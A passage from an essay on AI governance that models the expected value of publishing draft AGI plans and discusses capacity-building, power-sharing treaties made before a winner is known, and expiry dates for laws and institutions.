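Someone who has written a plan has to compare the harm it might do as a lasting mistake with the loss if leaders need a plan and have none. A simple model uses five quantities:

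- a is the chance that governments adopt the plan because the author published it.
- q is the chance that the adopted plan turns out worse than what they would have done without it.
- s is the chance that a bad plan persists once adopted.
- L is the loss that a good plan prevents.
- H is the harm that a bad plan does if it persists.

If a bad plan does no harm when governments soon drop it, the expected value of publishing is

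a × [(1 − q) × L − q × s × H]

Suppose that a is 0.5%, in the middle of the range suggested earlier for treaty blueprints with no official sponsor. Let q be 40%, s be 80%, and L and H each be 100 units. The expected benefit is 0.005 × 0.6 × 100 = 0.30 units. The expected harm is 0.005 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.16 units, so publishing has an expected net benefit of 0.14 units.

If the chance of adoption were ten times smaller, the benefit would fall to 0.030 units and the harm to 0.016, so publishing would still do more good than harm. A proposal that nobody adopts helps no one, so a low chance of adoption is a poor defence of a risky proposal, though authors sometimes use it. A low chance matters mainly because writing takes time. If that time is worth 0.05 units, the work is worth doing only when the chance of adoption is above about 0.18% (0.05 / 28, where 28 is the value of the bracket).

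Publishing does more harm than good if H, the harm an entrenched bad plan would do, is greater than L × (1 − q) / (q × s), which is about 188 units under these assumptions. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Harm at which the decision flips |
|---|---|
| None | 188 |
| AI makes every adopted plan permanent | 150 |
| Later officials remove half of the bad plans that would have lasted | 375 |
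| Criticism before adoption cuts the chance of a bad plan to 20% | 500 |
| Leaders are twice as likely to adopt the plan if it is bad | 94 |

The last row is a real danger because powerful people may prefer a draft because it gives them too much. With H at 100 units, that change alone would make publishing a mistake. Criticism helps most, and publishing years before anyone needs the plan usually brings more of it.

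Permanence affects the size of the harm more than its probability. If a bad rule lasts ten times as long and does ten times as much harm, H rises to 1,000 units, which is too high to justify publication in any row of the table. This is the main danger of an emergency plan, because its mistakes could last indefinitely while its benefits may last a few weeks.

A power-sharing treaty is different because its benefits also depend on whether it lasts. If good and bad treaties are equally likely to persist, s multiplies both sides and cancels out, so the decision changes at 150 units.

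Nobody can measure most of these quantities, but the model is still useful for finding out what two people disagree about. For instance, q compares the plan with what leaders would otherwise do, so a flawed plan doesn't necessarily have a very high q. Forethought describes the specifics of its draft AGI treaty as almost certainly wrong, but the treaty could still be better than one leaders improvised in a weekend.

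### Capacity before rules

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality", which puts building regulators' capacity ahead of writing rules, would change several of these numbers, because better-informed officials are less likely to adopt a bad plan and an agency that can update its own rules is more likely to correct one.

The "radical" part is how much governments would spend. The two authors argue that if AI may cause a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, governments should pay for almost anything that improves the odds, even if the money has a 95% chance of being wasted. They want governments to test advanced models, protect whistleblowers and help companies guard against spies, and they suggest a reserve corps of private experts to advise in an emergency. They also favour rules that take effect when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous capability.

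The capacity Winter and Bullock propose takes years to build, so if progress is very fast, governments that start late could enter an intelligence explosion without experts or rules. Winter and Bullock also accept that strict rules may become necessary once the dangers are obvious. Governments would then need a good draft of those rules, even though capacity makes a bad one less dangerous.

Government capacity could help leaders entrench their power. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their recommendations, although such powers would be useful against a sudden threat. They suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would make MacAskill's first ten-year stage harder for a would-be autocrat, unless the autocrat could change the law.

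### Agreements with a deadline

Waiting also has a cost when an agreement depends on nobody knowing who will win. In Forethought's example of two great powers, each with an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, an equal split was worth far more to both than the gamble. The same assumptions show how the opportunity shrinks. A power with probability p of winning, which would otherwise keep 1 unit, values the gamble as much as a guaranteed

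10,000^p units

This is 100 units at even odds and about 4,000 when p is 90%. It passes 5,000 when p is about 92%, and above that the stronger power will reject an equal split. At 99% the stronger power would still accept a deal, but only for more than about 9,100 units. The opportunity therefore closes gradually, as the weaker side's best possible terms get worse until no deal is possible.

The Outer Space Treaty may be a historical example of rivals agreeing to limits before they knew who would win. When the superpowers signed it in January 1967, neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first, and both gave up the right to claim it. But that right had little immediate value, unlike what countries would give up under a treaty on AGI.

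The example assumes that both sides will keep the agreement. Forethought's paper suggests that two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single breach and each could punish small violations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 worked somewhat like this, because limiting defences left both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation. But the United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. The paper also suggests that the two sides could jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the deal. But according to the paper, leaders might find such methods too strange to trust, and a country might be able to develop the decisive technology in secret.

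Keeping options open and making early agreements are therefore less opposed than they seem. A government can delay choosing safety standards and lose little if better evidence is on the way. Delaying a power-sharing agreement is riskier, because the new evidence would include who is going to win. Someone writing early therefore has more reason to work on power-sharing than on safety standards, though consent will be much harder to get.

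### Expiry dates and reviews

A mistaken plan does less harm if it expires automatically. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, which is also roughly the median lifespan of national constitutions. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless renewed, particularly on questions nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as the rights of AI systems.

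His main example is Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join an American-led project, and it led to a real change in voting power. The United States had most of the votes at first but accepted a limit of 40% in the permanent agreement. Forethought's draft AGI treaty follows the same pattern, with a 52% American share and a deadline for permanent arrangements. It is much less certain that a country that controlled AGI would give up its majority as readily.

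A review clause is weaker than an expiry date because, in the model, it lowers s only if somebody uses it. Since 1991 any of the main parties to the Antarctic Treaty has been able to call a conference to review it, and none has done so. An expiry date takes effect even if nobody acts, but it removes good rules as well as bad ones. A law that needs renewal every 20 years, with a 70% chance of renewal each time, has about a 24% chance (0.7^4) of lasting beyond 80 years. Expiry dates help most when later officials can tell good rules from bad and have time to renew the good ones.

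Calendar dates may also be the wrong way to decide when a law expires. Twenty years could include an entire intelligence explosion, so MacAskill suggests that a law might instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. However, the compute thresholds in current AI laws show how quickly such a number can come to have effects its drafters did not intend.

MacAskill hopes that a one-month pause in AI development could grow into a longer one as leaders see the need, or that a constitutional convention could adopt a one-year constitution and then renegotiate it. One commenter replied that renewing a constitution for longer and longer periods is itself a gradual lock-in. Another warned that opponents of a long pause will also oppose a short one if its supporters openly say they hope to extend it.

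The technology that could make rules permanent could also protect the right to change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made in ways its founders approved, such as by a democratic vote. An AI that enforced a treaty could then enforce its expiry date just as strictly. This would work only if no government could secretly retrain the AI, and checking that would require inspections at least as intrusive as those that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.
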